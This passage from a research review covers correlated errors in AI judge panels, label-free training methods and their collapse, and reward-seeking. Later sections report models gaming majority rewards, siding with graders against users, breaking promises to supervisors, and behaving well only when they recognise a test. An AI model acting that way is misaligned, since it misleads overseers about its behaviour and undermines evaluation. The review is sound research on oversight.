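$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7% of that gap.

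The most recent models in these studies appear in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked judges which of two responses was better:

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| smaller open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
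| six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar pattern in 130 earlier models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

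Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this correlation. If a model matches the key 92% of the time, half of the mismatches might be mistakes in the key. Any two good models would then both be marked wrong on those questions, which alone could produce a correlation of nearly 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected their result for the open-weight judges. But those judges make many more real errors, so faulty labels matter less for them than for frontier models.

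Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues studied, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three models from Google. Mixing strong and weak models made a bigger difference, as the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was 0.07.

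### What this does to a peer score

Shared mistakes already distort the marks that ordinary judge models give. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, and measured how much more similar each pair was than their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% to 41%).

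A peer score is based on similarity to the other participants' answers instead of a judge's opinion, so a model may gain by sharing their mistakes instead of the judge's. The gain under the expert's score depends on what the expert already expects. If the expert has the same misconception as the participants, it might raise the probability of the popular wrong answer from 60% to 90% after reading the source's answer, which gives the source a score of 0.41. An expert without the misconception might raise it from 5% to 50%, which gives the source 2.30 for the same mistake.

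That counts against small experts, which did best at exposing deceivers. The open-weight judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues had at most 9 billion parameters, and their errors were almost unrelated to those of frontier models. An expert with 135 million parameters would probably share even fewer of a frontier model's misconceptions, so it couldn't subtract them from the score. The experiments by Qiu and colleagues compared honest answers with deceptive ones, so they don't show how much a group of honest models would gain from their shared mistakes.

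## Language models trained and tested on pooled scores

A developer without an answer key can also score a single language model on how well its own answers fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called *Internal Coherence Maximization*. It assumes that the model has already learned concepts such as truth and correctness from its training text, so the developer only has to draw them out. The method searches for the true/false labels that fit together best across two or three thousand unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct". The developer then trains the model on those labels.

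### Labels that predict one another

The score for a labelled set $D$ has two parts:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log\Pr\big[y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big]-I(D).$$

The first part, *mutual predictability*, measures how confidently the model would give claim $x_i$ its label $y_i$ after reading all the other claims with their labels. The second part, $I(D)$, counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if they end in different answers, and responses A and B can't each be better than the other. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

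There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the method builds the set one claim at a time:

1. It starts with random labels on a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and prefers the one with the best score.
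4. It keeps the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the loss and as the search goes on.

The search can also relabel old claims. Wen and colleagues found that starting with every label wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

Without the second part of the score, the highest-scoring labelling may be useless. Suppose a model reads 99 claims marked "true" and gives a 99% chance that the 100th is also marked "true", whatever the claim is. Marking everything "true" then scores 100 × log 0.99, or about −1. Sensible labels that the model predicts with 80% confidence each score 100 × log 0.8 in total, or about −22. Marking everything "true" is blind agreement among the labels of one model. Like output agreement, mutual predictability doesn't subtract the part of the score that anyone could get by predicting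 from label frequencies alone.

If the set contains both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", giving every claim the same label produces a contradiction. Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions remained even when they were penalised, so the search also repairs them directly. When they removed the consistency requirement, the search almost always ended with identical labels on comparisons of chatbot responses, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions. The consistency rule for mathematics still allows every solution to be marked "false".

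### What the labels can and can't recover

In tests on common misconceptions and solutions to maths problems, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. They did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%.

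Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant. They first built, without human labels, a reward model to score responses during training. This model scored 75.0% on a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one built on human labels. The resulting assistant won 60% of its comparisons with an assistant trained with the human-labelled reward model. A third reward model judged these comparisons, so the result depends on how that model scores responses. Anthropic's released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, beat the same human-supervised assistant 92% of the time.

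The method can recover only concepts that are already prominent to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than guessing, because the idea of a good poem has no particular connection to the sun. A developer could have the same problem with a more ordinary preference, such as one for helpful responses. The rule "the longer response is better" also produces labels that don't contradict one another and that a model can easily predict from one another. If length were more prominent to the model than helpfulness, both parts of the score could favour labels based on length.

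The errors in the labels seem to follow the model's understanding. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same number of errors, placed at random, and these always gave worse results. They concluded that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success, and that the consistency rules mainly prevent collapse.

In the comments on the forum version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher mentoring a project to stress-test the method reported becoming more sceptical that mutual predictability is what makes it work. In simple settings, the project found that an older technique based on consistency alone did about as well as a version of the new method that reads the model's internal activity. Another commenter, who was replicating the work, thought that consistency and the words in the prompt, such as "truthfulness", mattered more than mutual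 predictability. These comments are brief, and they include no result for the case the mentor most wanted to know about, in which a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

### Rewarding a model for its majority answer

Internal Coherence Maximization settles on its labels before training the model on them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so a developer can also let the labels change along with the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their model wrote 32 answers to each maths problem. The most common final answer stood in for the correct one, and each attempt earned

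$$r(y)=\mathbf 1\big[\text{answer}(y)=\text{majority answer}\big].$$

This is output agreement between copies of one model. It worked surprisingly well at first with a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on competition problems from outside them. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, it achieved about 75% of that model's final performance.

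Part of such a gain can come from the model giving its most common answers even more often. Suppose that on 70 of 100 problems, the model's most common answer is right and appears in 60% of its attempts. On the other 30, the most common answer is wrong, and the right one appears in only 20% of attempts. On average, 48% of attempts are right. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model no longer finds the right answer to any of the 30 problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that when the reward goes to the model's most likely answer, the probability of that answer tends to 1, whether or not it is right.

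However, Shafayat and colleagues also found that the model's majority answers became more accurate when they trained it on the test problems themselves, without the answers. Concentration alone would have left those majority answers unchanged.

### The collapse into one answer

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while a model learning from the correct answers kept improving slowly. The reward jumped at about the same time as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. On one of the other sets, accuracy fell after more than two passes through the problems.

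*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. When asked about a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both attempts earned the full reward because all the other attempts had also ended in 0.

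No strategy can earn more than this under the formula above. Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction would reduce the constant answer's score to zero, because answers of 0 also match across different problems. It would barely lower an honest model's score, since two maths problems rarely share an answer. But it wouldn't correct a model that always makes the same mistake on a particular problem, or one that answers with a visible feature such as the first number in the question.

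The simplest fix is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues suggest finding that point with a small set of problems whose answers are known. This is a form of spot check, applied to the model as a whole instead of to single answers. The method then no longer works without an answer key, but the key can be small.

Other repairs change the reward. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) keeps the majority reward and adds one for novelty. At first, the answers become shorter and less varied, as they do under the majority reward alone. The model with the novelty reward later recovers a wider range of solutions, while the model without it stays collapsed for the rest of training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses original and rephrased versions of the same problems. The accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable on both versions, whereas it declined sharply under the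 ordinary majority reward. Rephrasing makes the collapse harder to reach but still rewards it, because a model that always answers 0 would agree with itself on rephrased problems too.

According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without labels works. The paper cites studies in which the model collapsed, reinforced its own preferences, or lost a correct answer because the consensus was wrong. It also cites evidence that some reported gains had other causes, such as test problems the model had already seen.

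### How training spreads traits it doesn't reward

The majority reward fails because the developer is rewarding the wrong thing. Training can also spread a habit that the reward never mentions, as long as the habit tends to appear in rewarded answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes the answer's probability. If the trait belongs to the answer itself, its average level changes by

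$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.1 and of wrong ones by 0.9. Suppose also that 20% of the answers follow a hint from the user, and 80% of these are correct. The hint-following answers are multiplied by an average of 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.06, so their share rises from 20% to 21.2% in one step, although the reward depends only on correctness. The replicator dynamics that Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes used for populations of graders follow the same arithmetic.

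Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints of varying accuracy, rewarding only correct answers. After 100 training steps, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation's running total closely matched the measured change, but this checks the calculation more than it tests a prediction, because the equation is true by definition and calculating $\omega$ requires the probabilities from both before and after the step.

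### Rewards pooled over many environments

Developers often train a model in many *environments*, which are kinds of task with their own ways of awarding reward. A habit that earns reward in only one environment then competes with strategies that earn reward in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures behind these changes with a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which it tests on several training set-ups and models. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

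A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of 40 steps, divided equally among the environments. Each environment has its own successful habit, whose weight doubles with each step there. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. Its weight grows by only 50% per step, but it grows in every environment.

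| Environments | Steps in each | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 11,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,024 | about 11,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | about 11,000 |

With a single environment, the local habit ends up with far more weight than the general strategy. With four, the general strategy has about eleven times the weight of any local habit, although the total amount of training is the same. If the general strategy started a thousand times rarer, it would need about twelve environments to match the local habits. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate after training, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is almost a straight line when initial rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

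The example assumes that practice at reading the grader in one environment carries over fully to the others. If a model learned the strategy separately in each environment, each version would get no more practice than the local habit, and variety would give it no advantage. The example also leaves out general strategies that developers would welcome, such as understanding what the user wants. Variety favours these too, so the outcome depends on which general strategy is more common at the start and earns more reward.

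Developers also usually rely on variety to remove a shortcut that a model has learned, by training it in situations where the shortcut fails. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates its grader earns a high reward in every new environment, just as a model that does what its developers intend would, so training doesn't penalise it.

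### Models that side with their grader

The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues train a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that change what it believes about the grader. They then observe whether its behaviour changes to match. They avoid stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested.

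In one copy of the model, the documents describe a grader that prefers a certain coding style $f$ and an opposing party $D$, such as the users, that prefers the alternative. In a second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The opposing party is essential because, in early trials with documents about only one party, the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that wrote what the grader liked might then have been trying to please the users.

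Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four *checkpoints*, copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 coding tests. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In conflicts between two of these other parties, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little.

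The average combines two tests in which the gap grew clearly against every opposing party with two in which the increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain. The trend might also arise because later checkpoints remember the documents better. The conflicts that don't involve the grader can't rule this out on their own, because better memory would magnify an existing preference for the grader but leave a preference near zero unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend.

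The next experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
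|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they hadn't made it worse. The belief that the grader rewards honesty brought the rate down. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the difference between conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

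To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short coding tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it gave the grader a slightly higher score than the users, even for the version trained to please users. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's preference for the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat for reward, and in these the average gap in the grader's favour was larger than in the originals. It was 86 points instead of 33 for one model, and 15 instead of 2 for the other.

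The trend may not hold for other training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't always lead to reward-seeking, though it doesn't overturn the measurements on o3, which was trained differently.

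### Averages over tests that a model recognises

The same problem affects tests of finished models. Developers usually summarise the results as an average, such as the share of cases in which the model behaved as intended. If the model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour may depend on that fact, as it may on any other visible feature of the task, such as the title of an essay.

Some models respond to tests in this way. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which the prompt itself presented a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. In another, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so it passed a test meant to detect reward-seeking even though it was seeking reward.

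The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often models recognise tests. A model might also suspect a test during ordinary work. Its suspicion then wouldn't distinguish tests from ordinary work, and the average from tests could still apply to ordinary work.

As a hypothetical example of the risk, suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in 99% of those. In real use, it thinks it is being tested only 10% of the time.

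| Good behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test | Average over the tests | Average in use |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 54.9% |
| 0% | 95.0% | 9.9% |

A model that never behaves well unobserved would lose only four points on the test average. Running more tests of the same kind would make the average more precise but not more relevant. A tester could instead report the two groups of cases separately, as Kong and Schoenebeck did with essays that looked alike. But only 40 of 1,000 tests would belong to the group that matters most, and these might differ in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

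Sorting the cases also requires knowing what the model suspected, which its written reasoning doesn't always show. OpenAI has published examples in which the late o3 checkpoint, during a hypothetical test scenario, reasoned about whether anyone was monitoring its work. But Højmark and colleagues cite findings by Anthropic that models can have such awareness without mentioning it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.
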